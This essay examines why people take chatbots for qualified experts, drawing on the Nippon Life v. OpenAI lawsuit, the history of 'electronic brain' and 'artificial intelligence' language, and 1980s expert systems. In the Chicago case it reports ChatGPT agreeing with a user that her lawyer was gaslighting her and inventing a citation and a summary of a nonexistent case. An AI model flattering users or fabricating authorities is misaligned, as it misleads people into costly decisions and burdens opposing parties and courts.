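# Why people take AI systems for intelligent experts, and how marketing language encourages it

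## What the misunderstanding is

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude answer questions about law, medicine, tax and almost anything else in clear, confident prose, and many people treat the answers much like those of someone qualified in the subject. A survey by the Pew Research Center (2026) found that about half of American adults use chatbots, and roughly one in four use them daily. The programs do expert work in many fields, so someone who expects a good answer will often get one. The misunderstanding is to assume, because the wording is human-like or the answer is fluent, that a chatbot also has the reliability and breadth of a human expert, and that a person answers for its mistakes.

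A lawsuit in Chicago gives an ordinary example of that step. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability-insurance claim against Nippon Life Insurance Company of America in January 2024 and released the company from all further claims. A year later she wanted to reopen the matter, but her lawyer wrote that she could not. The account of what happened next comes from the insurer's complaint against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT (Nippon Life, 2026), so it gives only one side. Dela Torre uploaded the lawyer's letter to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. The program produced an answer agreeing that he was. She fired her lawyers, asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement, and filed the motion it drafted. The judge denied the motion three weeks later, but she kept filing, and Nippon Life counts 44 motions and similar papers in her second lawsuit alone.

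Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, among other things. The suit was still pending when Kalish (2026) described it on 9 October in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. The number of filings is extreme, but using AI to write them is common. Kalish cites two studies that flagged AI writing in more than 18 percent of filings by people who represent themselves.

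Someone in Dela Torre's position could believe that the program understands her letter and her situation as a person would. She could believe that it is competent in law, so that its answers are right about as often as a lawyer's and over the same range of questions. Or she could believe that she can hold it to its answer as she could a professional, who may lose a licence or pay damages for bad advice. The word "expert" implies all three, but any one can be present without the others. ChatGPT passed the Uniform Bar Examination with a score of 297, as Nippon Life itself notes, but has no licence in any American state. The score is evidence of competence but does not make ChatGPT accountable. A court can discipline a licensed lawyer who gives bad advice, but that does not improve the advice. Neither the score nor the licence shows whether ChatGPT or the lawyer understood the question.

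Both sides in the Chicago case conflate these beliefs when it suits them. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* reports that OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill", and also that it is "a helpful tool and research aid". Kalish thinks the company wants the benefit of both claims. The claims are partly compatible, since a program can help with research without having the knowledge and intent that the law requires of an accomplice. But if ChatGPT has no degree of legal skill, it is hard to see what makes it a good research aid. Nippon Life insists that ChatGPT is no attorney, but also argues that the program was "aware" of the settlement because Dela Torre had typed in the terms.

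There is some law on who is accountable for a chatbot's answers. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, points to *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline liable for its chatbot's misinformation and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be separately responsible. So a user may be able to hold the company that runs the system responsible. It is unsettled how far this applies to general-purpose chatbots, and companies write their terms with the question in mind. OpenAI's terms forbid using the service for advice "that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", without a professional's involvement. Brenda Leong, who directs the AI division at the law firm ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that the aim was to shift responsibility to the user (*ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*). Nippon Life dates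 the ban to 29 October 2025, well after Dela Torre began filing. OpenAI said that it had not changed how the model behaves, so a user could get the same confident answer before and after the ban.

*Anthropomorphism* is attributing human thoughts, feelings, intentions or character to something that is not human. *Attribution of expertise* is treating a source's answers as those of someone qualified in the subject. It does not require anthropomorphism, since people trust medical encyclopedias this way without thinking of them as human. *Overreliance* is accepting a system's wrong output when checking would have revealed the error. It is a behavior rather than a belief, and it requires an error, so someone who files a correct draft without reading it has been careless but has not overrelied on the system.

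Dela Torre's own description of ChatGPT, in a filing that Nippon Life quotes, was "a tool specifically designed to help individuals like [her]", meaning people without a lawyer. There is no anthropomorphism in that, though there is a good deal of attributed expertise. (Nippon Life also finds ChatGPT's phrasing throughout her filings, so the sentence may not be entirely hers.)

### How a language model produces an answer

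The chatbot's answers come from a *language model*, a program that developers train to continue text. They start with a very large collection of writing, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of this text, the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the token that did come next more probable. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave that token, which is about 0.1 for a probability of 90 percent and about 4.6 for 1 percent. Training lowers the average penalty over the whole collection.

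Developers then train the model further on sample instructions with good responses, and on the preferences of people who rate its answers. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold what the model learned before, rather than adding a polite filter to an unchanged model. The weights then stay fixed while people use the product.

When a user sends a question, the software combines it with the earlier messages and the developer's standing instructions. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. This process repeats several hundred times for a page of legal argument. A setting controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token, which is one reason the same question can get different answers. In the Chicago case, OpenAI and Nippon Life describe this process to the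 court in nearly the same words but disagree about what follows from it.

A language model can write fluently and still be wrong because this basic training checks its guesses only against text, not against the world. When thousands of documents state the same fact, the most likely continuation is usually true. But the form of a statement recurs far more often than its particular content. American case citations all have two parties, a volume, an abbreviation, a page and a year, so a model can learn that pattern without having stored the case a user needs, and can then fill in plausible details. One of Dela Torre's filings cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* at a volume and page where Nippon Life found only an unrelated overtime dispute. When the insurer asked ChatGPT about the case, ChatGPT gave a summary of it. A person who writes legal prose easily has usually had years of legal training, so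 that ease is some evidence of knowledge, but a language model writes just as easily when it doesn't have the facts.

Chatbots can do more than guess, because many products search the web or a database and add the results to the text that the model continues, or pass calculations to other software. Lin cites a test of factual questions, FreshQA, on which retrieval of this kind improved the accuracy of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, by between 32.6 and 49 percent without changing the model. The reliability of an answer depends on the whole product and the kind of question, so it can't be judged from the training objective alone.

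Most users do not know how a chatbot produces its answers. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed an August 2025 survey of 2,301 American adults. Asked what a chatbot does when it responds, 28 percent said that it guesses the next words from learned patterns, and 45 percent said that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Regular users did no better, at 27 and 44 percent. Mishra suspects that believing the database explanation leads people to trust answers too much. That is plausible, but Mishra gives no figures on whether people who believe it check answers less, and chatbots with web search do look some things up.

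Mishra also reports that only 51 percent know that chatbots can make things up, but that figure comes from a question about what "hallucination" means, so it partly measures knowledge of jargon. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) asked about errors directly in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. Of the 1,503 Americans they surveyed in May 2025, 70 percent said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and a majority said that it at least sometimes makes up things that don't exist. People can misunderstand how these systems work and still know that the answers can be false.

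### The opposite error

People also give machines too little credit. The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting a task as intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess was a standard example of human intellect until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Critics then attributed the win to brute force. Reading printed text and recognising speech were also once central problems of artificial intelligence, and are now treated as ordinary engineering.

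Some philosophers defend the reclassification, and they may be right that chess needs less of what people had meant by intelligence than it once seemed to. But their argument is about the meaning of a word, and someone can deny that a calculator is intelligent and still trust its answers. The mistake with practical consequences is to conclude that a system can't be right about something because it only predicts words. Lin counts "just autocomplete" as a misconception, along with the belief that language models think like humans, because both are based on mistaking one real feature of the systems for the whole.

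This error also does harm. Lin recounts a 2024 randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning in which doctors gained little from access to GPT-4. They scored only 2 percentage points above doctors using conventional resources, a difference that chance could explain, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points above that same comparison group. In a follow-up trial with the same cases, doctors and the program made separate assessments, which the program then synthesised. The doctors' accuracy reached 82 to 85 percent, against 75 percent with conventional resources. Lin credits the change in procedure, but distrust may also have held the first group back, and the scores alone cannot separate the two explanations.

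### From wording to decision

The case against marketing language depends on three claims. A company's words shape what people believe about a system, that belief shapes how much they rely on it, and their reliance shapes what they or an institution decide. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any of them can be false while the others are true.

One user's history cannot show how marketing affected her beliefs. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, citing the complaint, blames OpenAI's marketing of the bar exam result for Dela Torre's belief that ChatGPT could function as her lawyer. But Nippon Life mentions no advertisement when recounting how she came to use the program. Its account starts with a letter she did not like, and the exam score comes up separately, in a passage about ChatGPT's lack of a licence. She may well have heard about the exam, but showing the effect of the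 wording would require comparing people who read the claim with similar people who read something plainer. It also matters which wording people see, since companies describe their products in different ways. Kalish notes that OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT predicts sequences of words, but had described its AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal in a report on a security incident.

Surveys are the easiest evidence to find on whether people believe and rely on chatbots, but it is easy to read too much into them. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. Between 63 and 70 percent trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information at least somewhat on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters, though on most topics respondents trusted experts more. The sample came from an online panel in which 93 percent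 had used a chatbot, compared with 58 percent of the UK public in a 2026 Ipsos study that Enock and Margetts cite, so the panel may be more comfortable with chatbots than the public is. In the American survey by Kelley and colleagues, only 11 percent found the results of generative AI very trustworthy, and about three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they check at least some of the time. These answers are self-reported, and people who check only some of the time can still miss an error in an answer that matters.

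People may also act on a machine's advice without any belief about machines. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports experiments with a total of 288 lay participants. Those who did not know the source of a piece of legal advice were more willing to act on a language model's text than on a lawyer's. They saw no label identifying the advice as an AI's, so something in the text itself seems to have persuaded them. Some may have guessed the source, since participants in another of the experiments told the two kinds of text apart better than chance. Saying on a questionnaire that one would act on advice also takes less commitment than filing a motion. Dela Torre had written to her lawyer about reopening the settlement four days before his reply was entered into ChatGPT. She may have relied on the program because it offered what she already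 wanted, regardless of what she thought it was.

Reliance does not always produce a bad decision either. The judge read the motion, found that "second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit", and left the settlement standing. But Nippon Life had to answer paper after paper, and it now wants OpenAI to pay for that work. In court, an opposing party has every reason to look for the mistake, but many schools and government offices have no such party.

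## How science fiction and psychology supplied the words used to sell computers

Much of the vocabulary in AI advertising is older than the products. Playwrights and novelists described thinking machines before anyone could build one, and engineers in the 1940s described the first electronic computers with words from the study of the brain. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) names several works of fiction that shaped how the public pictures AI. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) introduced the word "robot", although his robots are artificial living beings rather than metal machines. Isaac Asimov's story "Runaround" (1942) introduced his Three Laws of Robotics, which require a robot to protect people and obey them. In Murray Leinster's "A Logic Named Joe" (1946), a home computer becomes sentient and answers whatever anyone asks, including how to get away with murder.

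Bender argues that scientists and technologists who speak earnestly of thinking machines draw on their audience's familiarity with such stories. That is plausible, but she does not measure the effect, and some of the stories seem unlikely to help sell computers, such as Čapek's, in which robots kill nearly everyone. Fiction could also show people what a thinking machine would be like to deal with without explaining how it would work. John McCarthy, the mathematician who named artificial intelligence, makes this point in his memoir *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), writing that robots made good stories but that a storyteller needs ideas only about their effects.

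Computer designers began borrowing words from brain science when they designed the first modern machines. In 1943 the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a mathematical model that treated nerve cells as on-off switches. In 1945 John von Neumann used their idea in the first description of the modern computer's basic layout. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *Conjoined Twins* (2023) that von Neumann called the logic switches "neurons", the main parts "organs" and the internal store "memory". Engineers kept "memory", which people no longer take as a claim about minds. Von Neumann avoided calling computers brains, and in his last, unfinished lectures he argued that real neurons were not equivalent to switches.

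### The electronic brain

On 14 February 1946 the US Army and the University of Pennsylvania showed reporters ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer for calculating the paths of artillery shells. Martin (1995), in *ENIAC*, explains the event partly as a bid for money. Several leading scientists had called the machine a foolish use of government funds, and its makers wanted public support for a successor. Arthur Burks, a mathematician, told the reporters he would add 5,000 numbers together, then pressed a button. ENIAC finished within a second. It then took 20 seconds to compute the path of a shell that would have been in the air for 30 seconds.

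The next day's *Philadelphia Evening Bulletin* announced that a "30-Ton Electronic Brain" at the university "Thinks Faster than Einstein". Other papers called it a magic brain, a wonder brain and a man-made robot brain. The machine really was fast at arithmetic, but the Einstein headline described this as thinking. People take the same step when they infer a lawyer's judgment from a chatbot's bar exam score.

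Some of the people who built and studied the early machines objected. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's two inventors, told reporters that it did not replace original thinking. He also wrote to a high-school student that a calculating machine "doesn't know how to do algebra, but only arithmetic", though this still described the machine as knowing arithmetic. In November 1946 the London *Times* ran an article headed "An Electronic Brain". The physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tested ENIAC, wrote in to complain, and the paper printed his letter under a heading that called the term misleading. British journalists kept using the term, and a British government department promised a "New Automatic Brain" in a press release that month.

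Martin concludes that the press shaped public attitudes to computers for decades. She draws on 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947, and mostly examines the headlines because she reasons that casual readers see little else. An article could be more measured than its headline. The *New York Journal-American* ran the headline "Army 'Robot Brain' Does 100 Years Math in 2 Hours", but also reported the War Department's caution that the machine was no substitute for creative human thinking. The collection is good evidence of what newspapers printed, but it cannot show what readers came to believe.

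Researchers used this language too, not only journalists. *Imagining the thinking machine*, a study of *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* between 1950 and 1975, argues that Martin overlooks them. It is based on a close reading of roughly 100 articles from each magazine, chosen from about 1,800 on computing and related subjects. Scientists writing there compared computers to brains and living things, and described current failures as problems that would be solved in the future. In 1950 the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter suggested that the engineers of the large computing machines had copied their own brains without realising it. Two magazines with many expert readers cannot represent the whole press, but they are enough to refute the idea that only reporters were careless.

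The first popular book on computers was *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think*, published in 1949. Its author, Edmund Berkeley, was a former insurance executive and an active member of the new professional association for computing. Berkeley could honestly use the title because he defined a mechanical brain so broadly. According to Haigh, a machine qualified if it handled information, moved it from one part to another and had flexible control over the order of its operations. Readers could build one at home from some relays, two light bulbs and two paper-tape readers. Computers could think by Berkeley's definition, but a reader who saw only the title would have taken it as a much stronger claim.

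### When the brain was bad for business

Computer makers did not always want their machines compared to brains. *Penn State's Attack of the Giant Brains* describes research by Charles Yood, then a doctoral student in history, who found boxes of cartoons, articles and press releases about "giant brains" in IBM's archives. In one cartoon, a boss tells an employee that the company doesn't pay him to think, because it has an electronic brain for that. Yood found that the image made office workers fear for their jobs. The industry responded with a public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, against the idea that electronic brains would destroy jobs.

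The fear Yood describes was mainly among employees rather than customers. The customers were executives, and consultants assured them that computers would do a range of business tasks better than people could. The industry therefore had reason to promise superhuman performance to executives and play it down to employees. Yood says that by the late 1950s the rapid gains in office productivity had clearly not arrived.

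The calmer message was not entirely honest either. A 1961 government study of 20 companies found that only nine of 2,800 employees affected by a large computer lost their jobs. Yood thinks this number is misleading because some companies moved workers to other departments and relied on women leaving when they married or became pregnant.

IBM's own wording was also mixed. The company officially called its 701 an "electronic data processing machine". Barber (1954), reporting for the *Daily Mail* on a demonstration in which the 701 translated a sentence into English, gave that name but preferred "the world's greatest electronic brain". Time's *The Brain Builders* reported that IBM's president, Thomas J. Watson Jr., was applying to machines the slogan "THINK", which his father had applied only to men. That was the magazine's interpretation, and the words it quotes from Watson are about wanting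 to automate slow and laborious work. For the 1958 Brussels exposition, the designers Charles and Ray Eames made IBM a film that presented data processors as tools for large calculations. According to Eric Schuldenfrei, their work led to a significant shift in the company's public relations.

The change seems to have affected IBM's researchers too. McCarthy recalls that the company tolerated work on artificial intelligence until 1959 and was then intolerant of it until about 1983. He gives no reason, so the link to the campaign is only a guess. But the episode shows that a company may drop human-like language because it hurts sales, regardless of whether the language is accurate.

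### Two surveys, and a problem with the questions

In 1970, Robert Lee published the best-known early study of what the public thought of computers, though Martin dates the survey itself to 1963. Lee asked Americans how far they agreed with a list of statements about computers, then used factor analysis, which groups statements whose answers tend to rise and fall together. The statements formed two groups, one treating the computer as a beneficial tool for human purposes and the other treating it as an awesome thinking machine with a good deal of independence.

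The finding was about two attitudes, one that a computer is a useful tool and the other that it is something that thinks. The attitudes were independent, so you could predict little about how strongly someone held one from how strongly they held the other, and the same person could hold both.

Martin interprets Lee's results, and those of three later surveys up to 1991, as evidence that the "electronic brain" headlines had a lasting influence. She says that a significant number of people still agreed with statements such as "there is no limit to what these machines can do", but gives no percentages. One of Lee's statements also used the newspapers' own phrase: "electronic brain machines are kind of strange and frightening". People couldn't agree that the machines were frightening without also accepting that phrase, so the answers are weak evidence that the headlines had led people to think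 of computers as brains.

Perry Morrison put Lee's survey questions to students at the University of New England in New South Wales, Australia, in 1981 by Martin's dating. Noble and O'Connor (1986) report in *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* that the factor explaining most of the variation in the students' answers was a set of worries about lost jobs, dehumanisation, unreliable machines and their power over people's lives. In Lee's survey, it had been the view of the computer as a beneficial tool. The difference could mean that attitudes had darkened since the 1960s, but students at one Australian university are a poor match for Lee's American respondents. The factor that explains most of the variation is also the one on which people differ most from each other, so the result does not show that most of the students were worried.

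In 1984, Noble and O'Connor asked users of a computerised library catalogue at the same university whether they agreed with some of Lee's statements and others. The 271 respondents most firmly rejected two of the 15 statements about technology: that computers make important decisions better than people, and that they "have their own minds, which the user is powerless to alter". Respondents who came closer to accepting that computers have minds also tended to distrust them, while those excited by "electronic brain machines" tended to view the technology positively. The mental vocabulary therefore had no single effect on how people felt, and about 96 percent of the respondents accepted the catalogue anyway.

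### Naming artificial intelligence

The term "artificial intelligence" first appeared in a funding request by McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. They sought support for ten men to spend two months at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. They planned to proceed from the conjecture that people could in principle describe learning, and every other feature of intelligence, exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. Their seven topics were automatic computers, the use of language, networks of artificial neurons, the amount of work a calculation takes, self-improvement, abstraction, and the role of randomness in creativity.

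Bender argues that the name was marketing from the start. She says the proposers needed a label that would cover a diverse set of problems, appeal to a funder, and distinguish their work from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines led by Norbert Wiener. She adds that they avoided defending their central assumption or defining its terms by calling it a conjecture.

McCarthy's account supports much of this. In a book review reproduced in *John McCarthy and the 'AI' schism from 'cybernetics'* (2024), he wrote that one reason for inventing the term "artificial intelligence" was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'", whose focus on analog feedback he thought misguided. He gave another reason in his 1987 memoir. He and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had been editing a collection of papers, and Shannon wanted a modest title that would not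 seem arrogant. They avoided any phrase suggesting machine intelligence and called it *Automata Studies*, and McCarthy found many of the papers they received pedestrian. *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* quotes an account in which he concludes that he has learned his lesson and argues strongly for the new term. For the summer project, he wanted "to nail the flag to the mast".

McCarthy deliberately chose a bold name over a modest one. His stated purpose was to attract researchers to a particular goal and to keep others from mistaking it for something narrower. That is advertising in a broad sense, but it was aimed at colleagues and a foundation, which differs from selling a product to people who cannot judge it. Haigh, who also says that AI "began as a brand", similarly writes that researchers at a few elite institutions used the name to tie their work to lofty goals, win support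 and strengthen their place in the new field of computer science.

The proposal's text is also more careful than its title. It calls its premise a conjecture, which in mathematics is a statement that its author believes but has not proved. Three of the four proposers had mathematical training, so in using the word they openly acknowledged that they had no proof. They wrote that their idea about language had never been precisely formulated, and that their theory of creativity was "clearly incomplete". They were far too hopeful in expecting a significant advance on one or more of the problems in a single summer, and Bender is right that they left intelligence undefined. The name "artificial intelligence" spread without the proposal's cautions, which may have mattered more than any sentence in the text.

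The name "artificial intelligence" was in one respect more modest than earlier claims about computers. By Berkeley's standard, every computer was already a thinking machine. The new field reserved "intelligence" for hard tasks such as learning, forming concepts and using language, which Haigh calls a retreat from the more radical idea.

McCarthy credits the Dartmouth conference with an important part in the field's future, first because it named the subject. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500, half of what the group had requested. Some of the invited researchers never came, most of the others stayed only briefly, and McCarthy remembers no real joint work. Two years later, though, when he and Marvin Minsky proposed an AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, they met with enthusiasm "rather than with a blank stare". He also claims that the organisations that resisted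 the name longest contributed little. This fits poorly with his own account of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who kept calling their work "complex information processing" for some years but whose team was one of only two at Dartmouth with results from a working program.

Bender objects to the name "AI" today because it covers unrelated technologies. Programs that predict protein shapes, recommend films, match faces and write text all count as AI, so a seller can use one impressive program to make another seem impressive. Her point is strong here, since a chatbot's skill at writing does not make a face-matching system more accurate. She also says that the systems are all separate and purpose-built, which is no longer true of the whole field. A single language model can now translate, write software, interpret images and prove theorems. A buyer therefore has some reason to expect a leading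 chatbot to do many kinds of work, but no reason to expect the same of a hiring tool or a camera just because it is labelled "AI".

### Wishful mnemonics

Researchers could also mislead themselves with the names they gave their code. In 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott criticized his colleagues' habits in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*. Programmers use mnemonics, which are names that remind them what a piece of code is for. McDermott called a name a *wishful mnemonic* when it described a mental ability that the programmer hoped the code would have. Someone who labels the main part of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate. The label may persuade first the programmer and then other people that the program understands.

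He proposed giving the code a meaningless name, such as G0034, and seeing whether its programmer could still convince anyone that it understood something. If the programmer couldn't, the original name had made the claim convincing, not what the code did.

McDermott's best example was Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, a program that searched through possible steps toward a goal, guided by the differences between the present state and the desired one. He thought the grand name had caused a lot of needless excitement, and suggested "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. Haigh's history supports him. Newell and Simon's methods worked startlingly well on textbook logic, but disappointed when they extended them to other problems in the General Problem Solver. Readers would have known from the duller name where to expect trouble, because a program that depends on local features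 will struggle wherever those features are a poor guide to the goal.

McDermott objected to programmers naming code after a mental ability before testing it for that ability, because the name then tends to take the place of the test. By that standard, UNDERSTAND would be a fair name for code that had already passed a demanding test of understanding.

### How companies word their products now

Advertising works the same way on a larger audience, and some of it borrows directly from fiction. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, takes its name from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land* (1961), in which the Martian word "grok" means to understand something so completely that one becomes part of it, which makes the name a very strong example of a wishful mnemonic. When xAI introduced the chatbot in 2023, it also said that it had modelled Grok on *The Hitchhiker's Guide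 to the Galaxy*, Douglas Adams's comic novel about an electronic guidebook. Microsoft named its Cortana assistant after a character in the video game series *Halo*, an artificial intelligence who advises the hero. The effect of that name must vary with the audience, because only customers who know the game will already picture a loyal and highly competent adviser before they use the product.

Job titles are a less obvious marketing device. "Assistant" suggests someone helpful and subordinate who can follow instructions, which is harder for a buyer to test than a claim that a system is "PhD-level". "Agent" is more ambiguous because it has several established meanings. In AI research, an agent is any system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, which could include a thermostat. In law, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, who is often bound by what the agent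 does. Companies now use the word for software that carries out a task in many steps, such as searching, writing files and sending messages. This is close to the research meaning, but a customer may think of the legal one and assume that someone has settled who is responsible for the agent's mistakes.

In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Nanna Inie and colleagues, Bender among them, sorted human-like descriptions of AI into four kinds. Some present the system as a cognizer, which thinks, knows or understands. Some give it agency, as something that acts on its own account. Some use a biological metaphor, such as "neural" or "brain". Others present it as a communicator, which tells, answers and converses. These categories are useful for spotting human-like wording that sounds neutral, such as "tells you", which most people are more likely to miss than "understands".

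In a September 2024 announcement, OpenAI introduced its o1 models as "designed to spend more time thinking before they respond". "Thinking" presents the models as cognizers and "respond" presents them as communicators, while "spend more time" suggests that they decide how much time a problem deserves. Without these words, the description would read, "We have trained a series of language models to generate a long stretch of working text before the software displays an answer."

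The new sentence is duller but easier to question. A reader can ask how much longer the working text is, on which tasks it makes answers more accurate, and whether it ever makes them worse. OpenAI had test results that answered some of these questions, and the extra text does help a great deal with mathematics and programming. "Thinking" therefore conveyed something true, that the system does more work before answering, though the word also suggests reflection and judgment. But a reader who has never heard of tokens will learn less from "working text" than from "thinking".

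Bender's examples include "a country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, used in 2024 for the systems he expected. People can also apply terms for machines to themselves. Bender and her co-authors had called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that string words together by probability without reference to meaning. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied in 2022, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u". Bender reads this as an attempt to defuse the criticism. To the extent that it works, it does so by reducing the description of people until it also fits the machine, much as Berkeley reduced the definition of a brain.

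Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune, who study technical writing at Iowa State University, looked for mental verbs used with "AI" and "ChatGPT" in a very large collection of English-language news. They found that these pairings were fairly uncommon and that many were not anthropomorphic. "AI needs data" attributes no more of a mind to AI than "the car needs petrol" does to a car. Counting such verbs without reading each sentence will therefore exaggerate the problem. However, the study covered news rather than sales material, where a mental verb in a headline may reach customers as they are choosing a product.

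In a later column, *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now* (2025), Haigh says directly that calling language models artificial intelligence primes customers to believe the models have capabilities they lack. The models have gained many abilities since he wrote, so his claim about the products is now more out of date than his claim about customers.

### In defence of human terms

People usually defend human terms as useful shorthand. An engineer who says that a program "thinks the printer is offline" is not claiming that the program is conscious, and any colleague knows what the engineer means. A more precise description would be longer and often no clearer. Scientists in every field explain new things by analogy with familiar ones. The history of "memory" also supports this defence, because the word began as a startling biological metaphor and became a plain technical term as people got used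 to what computers could store.

But users could check what "memory" meant more easily than they can check "understands". They could learn what computer memory did by saving something and opening it again. A chatbot that "understands" a letter may give a fluent reply whether or not it has interpreted the letter correctly. Such shorthand is safest among people who could explain what it stands for, and users who get no clear correction may go on reading the word in its human sense.

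In *The Ethics of Terminology* (2023), the philosopher Ophelia Deroy rejects another defence of describing AI in human terms, which is that institutions are only speaking the public's language if ordinary people already think of AI this way. She mainly criticises the phrase "trustworthy AI" in official guidelines. She argues that the defence overstates the evidence about what people think. Their beliefs about AI may be inconsistent, or may be what philosophers call semi-propositional, meaning that people accept a sentence without having settled what it means. For example, someone can sincerely agree that a computer thinks without having decided whether this means more than that it computes.

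Lee's survey fits Deroy's description rather well. If one person can hold both the tool view and the thinking-machine view, an official who says "trustworthy AI" is choosing one side of an unsettled belief and lending it authority, not just reporting what the public believes. Deroy also objects to the idea that ethics can make progress with such terms and leave the philosophical questions for later. To ask whether a system is trustworthy in the way a person is, we need to know whether it can make commitments. If it can't, it makes more sense to ask whether the system is reliable and whether the company behind it deserves trust.

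Her argument is stronger against official documents, which people read for exact commitments, than against everyday speech. People can keep saying that a chess program "wants" to protect its queen, as long as nobody relies on that being literally true.

### Whether danger sells

Warnings can also serve as advertising. A company that says its system might be too dangerous to release implies that the system is very powerful, while sounding responsible rather than boastful. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2, citing the risk of misuse, and drew far more attention than a routine release would have. It published the full model nine months later. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Critics suspected that such warnings made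 the products seem more impressive and drew attention away from their more ordinary failings.

The history gives them some support. *Imagining the thinking machine* argues that controversy helped the early field, because even sceptics kept the idea of a thinking machine in front of the public. In 1946 the *Los Alamos Times* called ENIAC "a mathematical Frankenstein" and meant it as praise. But in the 1950s the computer industry spent money to dispel fear of computers. A machine that seems dangerous may impress an investor and alarm an employee, so whether danger helps to sell it depends on the audience.

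The thesis is less able to explain warnings from people who no longer had a product to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, left Google in 2023, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose equity worth most of his family's wealth. That June, he and other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They criticised the companies themselves, writing that they had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

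People who leave have interests too, including reputations and new careers, and their alarm may still make their old employer's technology sound impressive. That doesn't make them insincere. Kokotajlo's willingness to lose money is good evidence that he believed what he said, though it doesn't show that he was right. There is no such evidence for a chief executive's warning if the company goes on selling as before. The warning could still be true, but finding out requires examining the system.

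## Whether the claim of expertise is true

Companies sold "expert" programs long before chatbots. An *expert system*, typical of the 1980s, is a program that applies rules its makers collected from human specialists. Bolter (1984) described such systems as depending on hundreds or thousands of rules of thumb for diagnosing patients, judging whether a rock formation was likely to contain oil, or identifying organic compounds. A programmer could read the rules and see what they did not cover. Nobody can yet do that with the weights of a language model, so the older programs make it easier to compare the expertise buyers were promised with what they got.

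### Three rules and a dead car

Suppose a garage wants a program to advise drivers whose cars won't start. A programmer interviews a mechanic and writes down three rules:

- IF the starter is silent AND the headlights are dim, THEN the battery is low.
- IF the battery is low AND it is more than five years old, THEN it is worn out.
- IF the battery is worn out, THEN advise the driver to replace it.

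A separate piece of software, the *inference engine*, applies the rules. It starts with the facts the driver has typed in: a silent starter, dim headlights and a six-year-old battery. It then looks for a rule whose IF part matches these facts. The silent starter and dim headlights match, so it adds "the battery is low" to the facts. That fact and the battery's age lead to "the battery is worn out", which leads to the advice to replace it. Programmers call this forward chaining. Mycin, a Stanford program that recommended treatments for infections, worked backwards from a possible conclusion to the facts that would support it.

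Another driver types in the same facts, but his battery is fine, and the fault is a corroded cable connecting it to the car's body. The program again advises a new battery. He buys one, and the car still won't start. The mechanic would have glanced at the cable first, but never mentioned this in the interview because it seemed too obvious to count as a rule. The programmer can add a rule about cables once someone complains. Until then, drivers can't tell from the program's advice whether it is right.

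Real systems had the same weakness on a larger scale. *Expert Systems: Perils and Promise* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) points out that a typical expert system contained knowledge specialised for one task, often with no statement of that knowledge's limits. Mycin's rules linked symptoms to diseases, but the system had no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a treatment cures it.

### Selling the label

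Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik worked on expert systems at Xerox and believed in them, which gives their complaints about the label more weight. They wrote that people had used "expert system" as "a buzzword for funding and a flag to wave", and that the term had fed unrealistic expectations. Their best example is R1, later called XCON, a program that deserved its reputation. It checked customers' orders for Digital Equipment Corporation computers, identified missing parts and worked out how to fit everything together. The company almost cancelled it three times. Its staff had taken "expert" to mean that the program would be good from the start, but the prototype kept making mistakes.

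The developers put more than 50 person-years of work into expanding the prototype from roughly 750 rules to about 3,500, and by 1986 the system was configuring over 97 percent of orders for VAX-11 computers. Bobrow and colleagues had heard that it repaid its development cost every few months. They remark that nobody should expect a new employee to be an expert instantly either. So the label nearly made a good product fail by raising expectations too early, a risk that sellers of AI seldom mention.

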